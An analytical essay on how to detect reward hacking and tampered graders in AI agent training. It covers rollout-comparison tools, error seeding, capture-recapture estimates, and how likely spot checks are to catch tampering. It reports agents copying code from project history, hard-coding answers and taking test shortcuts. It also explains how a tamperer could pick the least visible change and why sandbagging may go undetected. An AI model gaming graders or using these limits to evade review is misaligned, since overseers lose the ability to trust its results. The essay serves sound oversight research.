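Some tools search rollouts for a behaviour the reader describes, so they help only if the reader already suspects something. Hodoscope (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) instead looks for actions that are much more common in one group of rollouts than in others. The groups might be different models on the same benchmark, or one model under different conditions.

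The tool has a language model summarize each action in general terms, such as "run the test suite", and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person clicks on points in those areas, reads the underlying actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the benchmark's builders have removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of commands for browsing the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points each.

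To measure the effort saved, the researchers counted how many actions a person would have to inspect before reaching the first bad one. The table compares the order Hodoscope suggests with a random order, averaged over repeated trials.

| Rollouts | Suggested order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, where only cheating can pass the tests | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with fixes visible in the project history | 3 | 29 |

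These figures correspond to a saving of 6 to 23 times, but they measure the sampling probability, not the recognition rate. Fixed rules identified the bad actions, so the calculation assumes that a person would recognize the first one immediately, which they might not. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching a project's history for the official fix, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue. A person who made the same mistake could approve a whole cluster of such actions, just as a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw approves every copy of it.

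The researchers' own investigations took less than ten minutes each and required them to read at most 12 actions. They had designed the tool, and two of the three problems were already public, so other readers might need longer. The test also ended at the first confirmed problem, so it gives little evidence of how many other problems a reader would find or miss.

Hodoscope highlights differences between groups, so it can miss behaviour that is equally common in all of them. If all the models had copied from the history of Commit0 at the same rate, the cluster would not have stood out. A hack that occurs in only one or two rollouts may not form a visible cluster at all. Missing shared behaviour is probably the more serious problem for a developer, since a flaw in a shared grader could lead every version of an agent to the same shortcut. Comparing different tasks or conditions might still expose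 the shortcut.

Examples of earlier hacks can help people or models find similar ones, but may also narrow the search. Zhong and colleagues added six examples to the instructions of several automatic monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of hacks caught by GPT-4.1 rose from 36% to 44%, while the share caught by GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples distracted the stronger model from its own reasoning. Whether examples affect human readers in the same way is unknown, but a team that gives reviewers a list of known hacks should check that the reviewers still find other kinds.

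### What a rollout reveals about its grader

Rollouts can reveal a bad grader because agents may cheat when they can't pass it honestly. Nine problems in EvilGenie had tests that contradicted the task or rejected valid answers. Three commercial agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at those problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. Gabor and colleagues identified two of the nine problems while reading runs, which may exaggerate the contrast a little. A reviewer still has good reason to check a task's tests when several agents hard-code answers to it.

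What a reader can see also depends on what the rollout includes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites tests on rollouts from agents that researchers had asked to cheat. Language models caught 62% of the hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they saw only its commands and their results, both at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Part of that gap may be artificial, because an automatic check flagged about a third of the rollouts with reasoning as still mentioning the instruction to cheat. METR found that seeing the reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

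Even a complete record of an agent's commands may not reveal a hack. Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector without the agents' reasoning, and the hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing, opening and searching files, which are also common in honest work. METR says some forms of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability, probably can't be detected from a rollout at all. An agent that makes a plausible mistake on purpose leaves the same record as one that makes it by accident.

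Readers can't detect a flaw from a rollout in which the agent never triggers it. If an agent writes a correct `median` function, it passes both the low-coverage grader and the sound one. A reader could review hundreds of such rollouts without error and still not learn that a test is missing.

HackTrace contains a natural test of this, because Jiang and colleagues gave agents the same tasks with different instructions. In one version, agents couldn't edit the tests, but the prompt told them to pass by any means and said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. About 22% of the rollouts on 125 test problems contained a shortcut. When the researchers removed that permission, the rate fell to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000 rollouts. An early prompt that only told agents the tests were read-only produced no shortcuts in 160 rollouts, but if the true rate were 0.9%, that would still happen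 by chance more than a fifth of the time.

The visible tests were equally weak under both prompts. Agents given the permissive prompt found shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones on 73 of the 125 problems, while agents given the neutral prompt took shortcuts of any kind on only ten. For at least 63 problems, a person could therefore have read all 32 of the problem's neutral-prompt rollouts without seeing an agent exploit a weakness that agents had exploited under the permissive prompt. Part of the difference is due to sample size, since the researchers collected about six times as many rollouts per problem with the permissive prompt.

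Changing the prompt doesn't always have this effect. When agents could edit the tests, the shortcut rate was 16.3% with the phrase "by any means necessary" in the prompt and 19.5% without it. A developer therefore can't assume that later rollouts will be as well behaved as earlier ones, or that a mild prompt will keep agents from exploiting a flaw.

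## Measuring a review team's miss rate with planted flaws

The miss rates reported so far come from other organisations' reviewers. A developer can measure its own team's miss rate by planting flaws in the graders the team is about to review and counting how many the team reports. Because the developer knows where every planted flaw is, it can also count the ones the team misses.

Harlan Mills proposed this method, called *error seeding*, in the early 1970s to estimate how many faults a program contained. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how it works. Someone adds artificial faults before testing begins, and the testers then find a mixture of artificial and real ones. If they found 60% of the artificial faults, Mills assumed that they had also found 60% of the real ones. The same arithmetic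 works for code reviewers.

### Planting, scoring and removing the flaws

A planted flaw has to change what the grader rewards, as the missing check and the altered expected value did in the `median` examples. A team's records of past flaws are a good source of ideas because they show which mistakes its engineers make. The most useful records are of flaws that reviewers missed and that were found later, since a set based on flaws that reviewers caught would be too easy.

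The person who writes the flaw should run a correct solution and a wrong one through the grader before and after adding it, to check that it has the intended effect. They should also write down what a report must mention to count as a find, as OpenAI's contractors did for their planted bugs. Each flaw then goes into a different grader, chosen at random from those the team will inspect. If twenty flaws were instead spread over a whole collection of 1,000 graders and reviewers inspected 10% of it, their sample would contain only about two of the flaws. The result would then be an estimate of *s* × *r*, and a very poor one.

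Reviewers must not know which graders contain planted flaws. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a teaching page on software testing, describes a procedure in which the testers don't know about the seeded faults at all. A team that repeats the exercise can't keep it secret for long, but it can still hide the timing, number and location of the flaws. The person who plants the flaws should not review in that round, and recent edit dates should not reveal which files were altered. Whoever confirms the reviewers' reports needs to be blind too, because *r* covers the whole process until the team accepts that a grader is broken.

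A reviewer's report counts as a find only if it identifies the planted flaw, because a reviewer can flag the right grader for the wrong reason. The scorer should also count false alarms.

After scoring, somebody has to remove every planted flaw, including the ones nobody found. A team that finds 12 of 20 would leave eight in place if it removed only the flaws it had reported. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* repeats a warning from a standard guide to software engineering that seeding faults "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". The safest arrangement is to plant flaws only in copies that the training system can't load. Otherwise, the person who planted them should use a list to restore each file, and a colleague should compare the restored files with the originals before training starts.

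### What 12 finds out of 20 establish

Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws. The estimated recognition rate is 0.6, but 20 flaws is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. At a true rate of 0.36, a team would have a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or more, and at 0.81 it would have a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or fewer.

| Planted flaws | Found | Estimated *r* | 95% interval |
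|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

If four reviewers share the twenty flaws equally, each sees only five, which is too few to show who is the best reviewer. Twenty flaws are also a weak test of whether the team has improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *r* from 0.60 to 0.75, a team would need about 150 planted flaws before the change and another 150 after it. Even finding all 20 is compatible with a recognition rate as low as 0.83.

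A team that can't write 100 flaws at once can plant a few every month and pool the results, as long as the reviewers and their working conditions stay much the same. The flaws also need to differ, because five copies each of four flaws may provide little more information than the four alone.

A team can also use the recognition rate to estimate how many natural flaws remain. Suppose reviewers found nine natural flaws in the same graders. If those nine are 60% of the total, the graders contained 9 / 0.6 = 15, and six remain. This estimate covers only the graders they inspected. If those graders were a random tenth of the collection, the whole collection has about 150 natural flaws by the same reasoning, of which the team has found nine.

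The estimate of six undiscovered flaws is very uncertain. Dividing nine by the two ends of the interval for *r* gives totals of 25 and 11 natural flaws, but even that range is too narrow, because chance also affects how many natural flaws reviewers find. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to derive correct confidence limits for Mills's method in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*. One way to calculate them is to treat the 21 finds as a random draw from all the planted and natural flaws. The 95% limits are then 9 and 31 natural flaws, so the number still undiscovered could be from zero to 22.

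### Whether planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones

All of these calculations assume that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find. John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, objected that planted flaws are much easier to find, because flaws like the ones programmers make by accident are difficult to write on purpose. If he is right, error seeding makes a team look better than it is. Suppose reviewers find 60% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones. The nine natural flaws they found then imply a total of 30, so 21 remain instead of six.

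Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumption on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task. They produced 408 versions with one seeded error each, and measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran, on average, before the error made it fail.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a summary of the experiment, reports mixed results. Both seeded errors and the programmers' own errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which supports the assumption that the two kinds are roughly comparable. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, as had been assumed. The assumption that errors don't affect one another was also false, because some seeded errors corrected an error already in the program. This is another reason to run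 solutions through a grader before and after planting a flaw.

The experiment answers only part of Musa's objection. It shows that people can write seeded errors that are hard to find, but not that they usually will. It also measured difficulty by running the programs, and an error that rarely causes a failure may still be obvious to someone who reads the line. In the low-coverage `median` grader, by contrast, a reader can easily overlook the missing check, but one wrong solution exposes it immediately.

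### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted targets on a far larger scale. With *threat image projection*, the X-ray system occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that the added images make threats less rare, which counteracts the tendency to miss rare targets, and give screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get. Airports also record each screener's hit rate. Under European Union rules, many airports send screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to remedial training, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

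The feedback and the extra threats complicate the measurement. If planted flaws keep reviewers alert, the recognition rate is a fair estimate for a team that continues planting them but probably too high for one that stops. Adding 20 flawed copies to a batch of 1,000 graders with ten natural flaws triples the number of flaws reviewers can find. A team that only wants to measure *r* should therefore plant flaws sparingly and over a longer period.

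Screeners said they sometimes recognized a projected threat because it looked artificial. To find out how common this was, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from an airport. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained visible artifacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a threat lying openly in a tray. About a third had at least one of these faults.

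In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger then tested whether the faults helped people find the threats. They divided the same 600 images among 83 other screeners and added enough harmless ones that only a quarter of the images contained a threat. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. The researchers estimated that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% if no threat lay at an odd angle.

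Artifacts therefore inflated the screeners' score slightly, but they didn't make it useless. Both the artificial-looking threats and the more realistic ones in the study were fictional, so the study can't show how often screeners miss real bombs, and it doesn't fully answer Musa's objection either.

### Grading the difficulty of planted flaws

The best reply to the objection is to measure how hard each planted flaw is to spot and report the recognition rate separately for easy and hard ones. Airports have enough data to do this. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured each fictional threat's difficulty as the share of its appearances that screeners missed, using an average of 376 responses per threat. A developer could do the same on a small scale by first showing each flaw to several reviewers from another team. It could also sort flaws by kind. Cook, who explains the related two-tester method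 for programmers, thinks the method's most questionable assumption is that all bugs are equally hard to find, but suggests that this may be true among bugs of one kind.

Suppose that eight of the twenty planted flaws are wrong lines and twelve are missing tests, and that reviewers find seven of the wrong lines and five of the missing tests. The total is still 12 out of 20. Suppose also that three of the nine natural flaws they found are wrong lines and six are missing tests.

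| Kind of flaw | Planted flaws found | *r* | Natural flaws found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong line | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Missing test | 5 of 12 | 0.42 | 6 | 14.4 |
| Both, calculated separately | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 9 | 17.8 |

The separate estimates add up to about 18 natural flaws instead of 15, so nine remain unfound instead of six, and nearly all of those are missing tests. A team that knew this would look next for untested requirements instead of rereading lines. However, the estimate for each kind is less certain, since 5 finds out of 12 are compatible with any recognition rate between 0.15 and 0.72.

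The table also shows how much the overall rate depends on which flaws the team planted. If 16 of the 20 flaws had been wrong lines and only four had been missing tests, the same reviewers would have found about 78% of the flaws. Two teams' scores are comparable only if their planted flaws were similarly difficult. Grading also can't extend the measurement to flaws harder than any the team thought to plant.

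### Estimating undiscovered flaws from two reviewers' overlap

A second way to estimate how many flaws reviewers missed, called *capture–recapture*, uses only natural flaws. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. In a code review, one reviewer's finds serve as the marked animals and a second reviewer's finds as the next catch. The method came into use for software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

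Let the first reviewer find *n*₁ flaws and the second find *n*₂, working independently, with *m* flaws on both lists. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the reviewers find 12 and 10 flaws, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16 different flaws, so an estimated four remain. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's ten flaws, or 60%. The formula assumes that the first reviewer also found 60% of all flaws, so the 12 on that list imply a total of 20. The second reviewer's finds serve as the planted flaws, so nobody has to write or remove any.

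Those finds are a biased set, however, because they contain few of the flaws that are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half with a recognition rate of 0.9 for both reviewers and half with a rate of 0.1. On average, each reviewer finds 50 flaws, 41 of which the other also finds. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 flaws in total. Since the reviewers have found 59 different flaws, they would conclude that only two remain, when 41 do. The estimate is too low because both reviewers found mostly the same easy flaws, which made the overlap large. Adding reviewers doesn't help to count flaws that nobody can see, because those flaws never appear on any list.

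The formula can also overestimate the total. If each reviewer is good at finding the half of the flaws that the other is bad at finding, only nine flaws are on both lists, and the estimate is 278. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. At Lucent, where the lists of two separate pairs had practically nothing in common, it would often have given a huge total or no total.

In inspection studies, undercounting has been the more common problem. Briand and colleagues used reviews by NASA professionals of four requirements documents, each in two versions. Each document had a fixed set of known defects, such as 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine. The researchers combined the individual reviewers into every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimated number of defects with the known total. The typical estimate was too low, and with fewer than four reviewers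 no variant of the method was accurate enough to recommend. With three reviewers, the best variant still had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, variants that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that estimates were too low when real reviews didn't meet the method's assumptions. They tried to correct this by grouping defects by how many reviewers had found them and estimating each group separately. Their participants looked for spelling and grammar mistakes, though, so the correction might not work as well for code. Walia and Carver (2008) used students' requirements documents in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*. The estimates were too low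 after one inspection and too high after two, but were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

Few teams can spare four reviewers for one grader. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, therefore asked whether two are enough for that simpler decision. They simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects under each of 48 combinations of reviewer skill and defect difficulty. The best choice was a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adjusts for small numbers:

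N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the reviewers who found 12 and 10 flaws, this gives an estimate of 19.4 instead of 20, and it still gives an estimate when two reviewers find none of the same flaws. In the simulations, it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice.

An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. In El Emam and Laitenberger's example, reviewers find 20 of 30 defects, and a team wants them to find at least 57%, the average for inspections in a review of the literature. If the method undercounts by 20%, the team believes there are 24 defects and that reviewers have found 83% of them. It accepts the document, which is the right decision because the true share, 67%, is also above 57%. But if reviewers find only 15 of the 30, the same undercount makes the share appear to be 62.5% instead of 50%, and the team wrongly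 accepts the document. A team therefore usually has better reason to act on an estimate that many flaws remain than to stop because an estimate is low.

### What an audit that finds nothing can rule out

A known recognition rate is most useful when reviewers find no flaws at all. Suppose they inspect a random 10% of a collection and report nothing. With *D* flawed items, the chance of that result is (1 − sr)^D, if each item is sampled and recognized independently. The largest *D* for which this chance is still at least 5% is the whole-number part of

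log(0.05) / log(1 − sr)

When *sr* is small, 3 / (sr) is a good approximation. The table gives the exact limits for a perfect reviewer, for the estimate from the 20 planted flaws, and for the two ends of its confidence interval.

| Recognition rate | 10% inspected | 30% inspected | All inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 35 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 48 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.36 | 81 | 26 | 6 |

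Suppose a team inspects 100 of 1,000 graders and finds no flaws. If it assumes its reviewers are perfect, it would conclude that fewer than 3% of the 1,000 are flawed. At the measured catch rate of *r* = 0.6, the upper limit is almost 5%, and at the low end of the interval for *r* it is about 8%. To get the same limit as perfect reviewers, 28 flawed graders, a team with *r* = 0.6 would have to inspect about 167 graders instead of 100 and still find no flaws.

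The probability that the collection is clean also depends on how common flaws were to begin with, so none of these limits gives that probability. Suppose experience suggests that half of such collections have no flaws and the other half have 20 flawed graders each. If reviewers find no flaws in a 10% sample, the chance that the collection is flawed falls from 50% to 11% with perfect reviewers, but only to 22% if *r* is 0.6 and to 32% if *r* is 0.36.

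The limits also fail if one flaw has spread to many graders. If the chance that the reviewer can see that flaw at all is *r* = 0.6, the audit has at least a 40% chance of finding nothing, however many graders contain the flaw.

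## How far these rates apply to subtle grader tampering

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people notice tampering in reward code. The closest evidence comes from voting software, where a small deliberate change can also alter the result without causing a visible failure.

### Deliberate flaws in voting software

Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner deliberately added a flaw to Pvote, a finished voting program designed to be as secure and easy to verify as possible, and tested whether reviewers could find it. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints Wagner's account of the conditions, which favoured the reviewers. The reviewers knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug, and they had a document arguing in detail why the program should be secure. They could also question the designers. Yee and Wagner warned the reviewers to treat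 the designers as adversaries who might lie, but promised truthful answers to anything the reviewers could check independently.

The bug would have gone undetected in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. In this account, Wagner invites readers to look for the bug themselves but doesn't say how many reviewers found it.

A university computer security course produced a rough detection rate. Pairs of students made malicious changes to a voting program of about 2,000 lines, and each pair then had a week to audit two other pairs' versions. Two pairs audited each version. About two-thirds of the malicious changes were found by both pairs, and all but one were found by at least one pair. A pair therefore found roughly 80% of the changes on average. If the two students in a pair had worked independently and been equally able,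 each would have found about 55%.

Those students had advantages that a reviewer of graders would lack. They had just spent two weeks tampering with the same program, so they remembered much of the original, and they knew that their classmates had tampered with it too. They sometimes noticed a change without working out what it did, so the rate would be lower if finding a change also required identifying its effect.

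In a more recent test cited by Rajan, a language model detected malicious patches on SWE-bench Verified with 55.4% accuracy. Random guessing would have scored about 50% if half of the patches were malicious. The test didn't measure human reviewers, and its accuracy figure doesn't show what share of malicious patches the model caught, because accuracy counts false alarms as well as misses.

Any recognition rate for people inspecting tampered reward code is therefore an extrapolation, including the rates assumed in the scenarios below.

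### How the reviewer's task differs

The table compares the main code review experiments with a routine spot check that happens to include a tampered grader. The last column is a judgement about the direction of each difference.

| Condition | Main experiments | Tampered grader in a spot check | Likely effect on *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Often a document describing what the program should do | A prompt for the agent, but perhaps nothing on what the tests should cover | Lower |
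| Visibility of the flaw | Reviewers found 3% to 65% of security flaws without a warning | Unknown, and partly the tamperer's choice | Lower |
| Warning | Participants often knew there was something to find | No credible warning for each file | Lower |
| Rarity | A flaw in nearly every program | Perhaps one grader in hundreds | Lower |
| Amount of material | Mostly a few dozen to a few hundred lines | Often a short grader, but many in a row | Either |
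| Author's aim | Honest mistakes, or flaws that researchers planted | The author wants reviewers to miss it | Lower |

Most of the differences point to a lower recognition rate, but a team can't multiply their effects as if they were independent. Five reductions of 20% each would turn a recognition rate of 0.6 into 0.2, but this would count some causes twice. For example, reviewers who have had no warning and reviewers who rarely see a flaw both miss flaws because they don't expect to find any. No experiment has varied all of these conditions together.

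The lack of a specification matters more when the prompt doesn't determine how an answer should be scored. The prompt for `median` is enough to establish that 3 is the wrong answer for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. But a prompt for a written summary may not say how much weight a grader should give to accuracy, so a reviewer could see a weight that someone had deliberately changed and think it was a reasonable choice.

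### Why the measured rates may be too high

Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake by accident, a tamperer can think of several changes that would each reward the wrong behaviour and choose the one that reviewers are least likely to recognize.

To see how much this could matter, let the recognition rates of possible changes be spread evenly from 0 to 1. A change picked at random has an average *r* of 0.5. Now let the tamperer come up with five changes and keep the least visible. The lowest of the five rates is above some value *x* only if all five are, which has probability (1 − x)^5. Adding up that probability over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives the expected lowest rate:

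∫₀¹ (1 − x)^5 dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

With *k* changes to choose from, the expected lowest detection rate is 1/(k + 1), or about 0.09 for ten changes. The same reviewers would catch half of the accidental flaws but a sixth or less of the deliberate ones.

This is an extreme case because it assumes that the tamperer knows exactly how visible each change is. A tamperer who identifies the least visible of five changes half the time, and otherwise picks one at random, would have an average *r* of about 0.33. The result also depends on how much the changes differ. If their rates all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest of five would average 0.43, only slightly below the mean. The range in the security experiments was much wider, which suggests that a deliberate author could lower *r* by choosing among possible changes.

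OpenAI's work on CriticGPT provides some evidence that selection makes flaws harder to see. McAleese and colleagues report that screening planted bugs against a model critic made them noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the models to find. They don't report how much harder the bugs were to find, so their result supports the direction of the effect but not the figure of 0.17.

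Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, cites a verifier that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The review concludes that audits of a fixed set of outputs may understate how often an agent in training will produce wrong work that the grader accepts, but notes that nobody has measured this directly. A reviewer who tests a grader on last month's solutions could have the same problem.

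Nobody complains when work is wrongly accepted, either, and auditors tend to start from failures. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit of five benchmarks for agents that operate computers. The auditors found that 15.3% of 150 sampled failures were really successes, but they didn't check any of the passes.

The altered `median` grader would probably attract attention sooner, because it also rejects the correct function. Tampering that only makes the grader accept more solutions would not change honest agents' scores.

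Even someone who examines the passes may not see what is wrong with them. The same paper cites a test of AI judges on 232 runs in which an agent had caused harmful side effects, such as changing something it should have left alone. The best judge named the right kind of mistake in 24.1% of these runs. No comparable figure exists for people, but they too would have to look beyond the requested result to notice the damage.

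### Why the measured rates may be too low

Reviewers of graders also have advantages that most participants in the experiments lacked. Many graders are short, and a reviewer can run them. Baum and colleagues found that people caught a larger share of defects in a small change than in large ones, so a twenty-line grader should be easier to review than most of the code in these studies.

However, reviewers can still miss tampering in a grader that is short and easy to run. OpenAI's contractors could run the short code they reviewed, yet they missed many planted bugs that the models caught. Running a grader on a correct solution also won't reveal tampering that affects only incorrect ones.

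#### Submitting work known to be wrong

A more promising check is to submit solutions that should fail and see whether the grader accepts them. Researchers have done this on a large scale with graders whose weaknesses were presumably accidental. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites a test in which the released verifiers of MathConstruct, a mathematics benchmark, accepted all 127 invalid constructions that applied to them. In another test it cites, the official verifier of KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, missed 16.9% of the faults for which researchers had a concrete example. Rajan cites a project in which AI agents tried to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks and succeeded on 323, or 16%. A language model confirmed the hacks, and people checked 49 of the environments by hand.

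These results show that wrong submissions can expose weak graders, but they don't measure the chance of exposing a tampered one. A wrong solution reveals tampering only if it is the kind the grader was changed to accept. If a tampered grader accepts one of twenty plausible kinds of wrong solution, a reviewer who tries five of those kinds at random has a 25% chance of detecting the tampering. A tamperer who chooses an unusual kind of wrong solution would lower that chance further.

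Reading the code can sometimes reveal the same weakness. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* mentions a bug report on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, from someone who had read the source code and noticed that the grader for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records. This shows that a careful reader can think of such a case, but we can't infer from one report how many others read the code and missed it.

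#### Comparing versions

Wagner removed part of the Pvote documentation before publishing his challenge because it contained the original code, and anyone who compared the two versions could have found the bug quickly. The university course also forbade students to compare their classmates' programs with the original. Both decisions suggest that the organisers expected a comparison to make the task much easier, but neither exercise measured the difference.

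A comparison shows the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to judge what the change does. For the altered `median` grader, it would show a single line in which 2.5 had become 3, and someone who thinks the median is 3 would take that for a correction. In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, participants were also reviewing a change rather than a whole program, and 79% missed the negative-number flaw at first. But that change had about 140 lines, and a one-line edit to an approved grader leaves the reviewer much less code to check.

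Comparing versions of a grader is most useful when a team seldom edits its approved graders, because an unexpected edit is then suspicious in itself. It can't help if the tamperer wrote the first version or if the team's records of earlier versions are unreliable.

#### A second chance in the rollouts

A reviewer who misses a flaw in a grader may still notice its effect on the agent. During the training run in *Avalon-M1*, researchers audited the records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions from 147 environments each time. Automatic checks searched for suspicious commands and for large groups of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant that an agent could earn that score by always giving the same answer. The researchers also rebuilt the agent's submitted work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and checked what it did.

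If every environment appeared in a round, that makes 441 sessions, or 0.4% to 4.4% of the total. The top scores are a sensible place to look for undeserved reward, but they are less informative when hundreds of sessions tie for full marks, as they would with an all-or-nothing grader like the one for `median`. The paper doesn't estimate how many undeserved rewards the audits missed, so we don't know how well this second chance works.

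### When two checks fail together

When a team both reads its graders and submits wrong solutions to them, the chance that at least one check catches a tampered grader depends on whether the two checks miss the same flaws. Suppose reading catches 30% of tampered graders and wrong submissions catch 60%. If the checks are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, so the team catches 72%. If wrong submissions catch every grader that reading catches, reading adds nothing and the team catches 60%. In the best case, the two checks never catch the same grader and the team catches 90%.

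The EvilGenie experiment shows how two checks drawn from the same source can miss the same flaws. Gabor and colleagues made their hidden tests by setting aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the clearly specified problems, Claude Code submitted 30 heuristic solutions, which relied on a shortcut instead of solving the whole problem. The visible tests rejected 24 of them, or 80%. The hidden tests rejected only three of the remaining six. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, and there were fewer hidden tests than visible ones. But if a problem's original tests lack the input that would expose a shortcut, the hidden tests taken from them will lack it too.

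Related checks can also complement each other. McAleese and colleagues trained language models to classify code as altered or unaltered. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the model critics, which were similar language models with a different task, still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training with tests that accept some wrong programs, recommends combining readers that fail in different ways: models from different families, readers with different instructions, and people. It argues that such a group can miss few flaws even if no member is better than the model that wrote the work. The study also found that, for all three model families it trained, an inexpensive audit of the tests predicted where they would reward wrong programs. This is encouraging for checks before training, but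 the wrong programs were honest errors and nobody had tampered with the tests.

If the same person reads a grader and writes wrong solutions to test it, both checks are likely to miss the same flaws. A reviewer who doesn't think of even-length lists won't notice that the low-coverage `median` grader lacks a test for them, and won't write a function that fails on them. The two checks should be more independent if a colleague writes the wrong solutions from the prompt alone.

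### What different recognition rates would mean

The table applies the detection formulas to a spot check of 10% of a large collection. The three values of *r* are assumptions. A rate of 0.6 is close to what reviewers achieved on well-known security flaws, and 0.3 is close to the share who found the negative-number flaw in one of two attempts. A rate of 0.1 represents cases where the tamperer has many options or reviewers have stopped expecting to find anything.

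| Assumed *r* | Twenty different flaws | One flaw in twenty copies | One tampered grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71% | 53% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 9% | 1% |

The middle two columns give the chance of catching at least one of twenty flawed graders. For tampering, twenty copies of one flaw are probably more realistic than twenty different flaws, because one person or agent may make the same change in several places or change code that many graders share.

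The last column may be the most relevant, because a tamperer might need to alter only one grader. A spot check would then miss the tampering at least 94% of the time at any of these rates, mostly because reviewers would never open the altered file.

At *r* = 0.1, inspecting every grader would raise the chance of catching at least one of twenty different flaws from 18% to 88%, but it would raise the chance of catching a copied flaw only from 9% to 10%.

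An automatic check can raise the chance of catching a tampered grader more than better reviewers can, because it can cover the whole collection. If a team submits a set of wrong solutions to every grader, and these solutions expose 30% of tampered graders, the team has a 30% chance of catching a single tampered grader. A spot check by reviewers with *r* = 0.6 has a 6% chance. The 30% is another assumption, but the automatic check would do better than the spot check at any rate above 6%.

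### An experiment that would narrow the range

The gap between 0.6 and 0.1 is large enough to affect how useful a spot check is, and a moderately sized experiment could narrow it. Forty engineers who normally review environments would each inspect 100 graders with their prompts, 98 of them sound and two flawed. To create the flawed graders, the experimenters would write five possible changes for each of many graders, all with a similar effect on the reward. In each reviewer's set, one flawed grader would contain a change picked at random from the five, and the other would contain the change that its writer expected reviewers to miss.

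Comparing the two would measure the selection effect directly. With 40 inspections of each kind, the experiment would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5 and 0.17. If authors are only moderately good at judging visibility, and the true rates are 0.5 and 0.33, it would need about 140 of each. The flaws should also vary in difficulty, which reviewers outside the experiment could rate beforehand. Each flaw should appear in only a few reviewers' sets so that no single flaw dominates the result.

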